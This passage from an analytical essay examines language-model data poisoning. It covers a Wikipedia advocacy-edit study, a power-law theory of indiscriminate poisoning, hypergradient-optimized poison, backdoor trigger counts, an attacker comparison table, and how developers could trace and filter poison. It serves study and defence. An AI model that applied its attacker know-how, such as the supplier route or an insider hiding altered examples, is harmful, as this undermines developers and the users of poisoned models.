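Some people who want to change a model's behaviour don't need to hide anything. Brazilek and colleagues studied 125 edits to 115 Wikipedia articles by a group called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, who added sourced information about animal welfare to pages on subjects such as supermarkets, restaurants and politicians. The edits follow Wikipedia's rules, so moderators have no particular reason to remove them.

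To measure the edits' influence, the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on 118 of the edited passages and 118 random passages from Wikipedia. They used MAGIC to find which passages most affected the model's predictions on 80 questions and answers about animal welfare. The ten most influential passages were all from the campaign in each of five random orderings of the data. For general questions about the same companies and people, four to six of the top ten were from the campaign, as one would expect by chance. Training on the edits also lowered the model's perplexity on other text about animal welfare from 11.9 to 8.4.

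This evidence is weaker than it looks. Half of the training data came from the campaign, whereas 125 edits would be a tiny fraction of a real corpus. The random passages were not about animals, so almost any text on animal welfare would have outperformed them. The study also measured prediction, not what a chatbot tells people, and one of the three researchers belongs to the group whose edits they studied. The study does show that plain, relevant text influences a model on the text's subject without any optimization, and that this kind of text is the easiest to get into a corpus.

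#### Making the whole model worse

For indiscriminate poisoning, the share of poisoned data matters again. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much language models' perplexity on clean text rose when a share $\varepsilon$ of their pre-training data was unoptimized poison. The increase relative to clean models roughly followed a power law, $C\varepsilon^a$, where $a$ was not a whole number and varied with model size and training length.

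Their theory starts from the simplest case, a model that has reached the minimum of its loss on clean data. If training responds smoothly, a small share of poison moves the parameters in proportion to $\varepsilon$, but the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises only with the square:

$$\varphi(\theta_\varepsilon) - \varphi(\theta_0) \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\, d^{\top} G\, d, \qquad d = H^{-1}\nabla L_{\text{poison}}(\theta_0)$$

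Here $G$ is the curvature of the loss on clean evaluation data, and $H$ is the curvature of the training loss. In the ridge example without a penalty, suppose that every clean label is 2 and a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is 0. The trained parameter is $2(1-\varepsilon)$ and the validation loss is $2\varepsilon^2$. Poisoning 1% of the labels gives a validation loss of 0.0002, and poisoning 10% gives a loss 100 times as large.

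The same flatness is a problem for anyone following a hypergradient. At the clean minimum, the derivative of the clean loss with respect to the share of poison is exactly zero, so the hypergradient gives no direction for the first step. Real models aren't exactly at the minimum of the loss an attacker cares about, which leaves a small slope to follow.

The exponents that Halder and colleagues measured were not 2, which suggests that real training does not respond smoothly in this sense and counts somewhat against the smoothness premise too. They reproduce fractional exponents in a simplified regression model where a few rare examples carry much of the information. In one version, cutting the poison a hundredfold reduces the damage only tenfold when clean data is scarce, but a hundredfold when clean data is plentiful. This is because a single poisoned example can dominate a feature that few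 clean examples cover, while more clean data would dilute it. A backdoor trigger looks like the extreme case of scarcity, since no clean document contains it. That would help explain why a backdoor takes a fixed number of poisoned documents while general damage takes a share of the training data.

An outsider would probably struggle to poison enough data to do much damage. Even with an exponent of 1, going from 1 per cent poison to the 0.00016 per cent that 250 documents represent for a 13-billion-parameter model would reduce the damage more than 6,000-fold. Halder and colleagues caution that their law may not extend to very small shares, so this is only a rough estimate. But optimized poison would have to be thousands of times as harmful as ordinary poison to make up the difference, and the 17-fold improvement of Engstrom and colleagues over the best earlier attack falls far short of that.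 Hypergradients have their clearest advantage over simple methods in indiscriminate poisoning, which is also the least realistic goal against a model trained on the whole web.

### What each attacker would gain

| | Outsider | Supplier of fine-tuning data | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the victim | Public tools and datasets | Own data, and perhaps the base model | The real training run |
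| Affordable hypergradients | Small proxies, short segments | Whole fine-tuning runs | The real run, if nobody notices the computing |
| Main obstacle | Filters, rewriting and later training | The customer's checks | Getting caught |
| Simpler alternative | Plain text in larger amounts | Trial and error, as in *Pick Your Poison* | Changing the data or the model directly |

The outsider gains least. Most of what makes hypergradients powerful is detailed knowledge of one training run, and an outsider doesn't have it.

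A supplier is in a much better position. Many companies fine-tune published models, so the supplier may be able to download the exact starting parameters and imitate the rest of the process for a few thousand dollars. The supplier may be able to alter only a few examples without anyone noticing, so the quality of each one matters more. The supplier still doesn't know the customer's other data and settings. If hypergradients beat trial and error on fine-tuning data, the supplier is the attacker they would help.

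Engstrom and colleagues assume an attacker who has the full training set and the algorithm, and an insider comes closest to this. But someone with that much access can usually do harm more directly, and four extra passes through a large pre-training run would be hard to hide. Hypergradients might still appeal to an insider who wants to leave no obvious trace, since slightly altered training examples look less suspicious than altered code, though this is speculation. In either case, company security would matter more than the mathematics.

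### What the defender knows

The developer has the real training run, which outsiders and suppliers have to guess, so it doesn't need a proxy. It also doesn't need 800 outer steps, because a single hypergradient through the actual run estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour. And as Souly and colleagues note, the attacker has to commit to the poison first, after which the developer can inspect both the data and the finished model.

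The Wikipedia study is a small example of this kind of investigation. From 236 passages, MAGIC identified some from a particular campaign as the source of a particular influence. This worked because the researchers knew which questions to ask. A hypergradient needs a score to differentiate, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger has no score for the hidden behaviour. Ordinary scores don't reveal it either. When Hu and colleagues poisoned models during pre-training, their average benchmark score stayed within a point of the clean models', and without the trigger they ran the attacker's program in at most 0.06 per cent of samples.

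So hypergradients are more useful to a defender after something has gone wrong than before. Even then, tracing the cause through pre-training would take about four more passes through the most expensive computation the company has ever run, and the damage may be hard to repair. *Be Kind, Rewrite* notes that nobody yet knows how to effectively remove a backdoor that a deployed model learned in fine-tuning. For pre-training data, filtering and rewriting are cheaper and don't require the developer to guess the trigger.

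The developer needs much less compute when the data comes from a supplier. Four passes through the fine-tuning run in the cost table would take less than an hour and a half on one GPU. A company could do that for every new batch of data and for every harmful behaviour it knows how to test.
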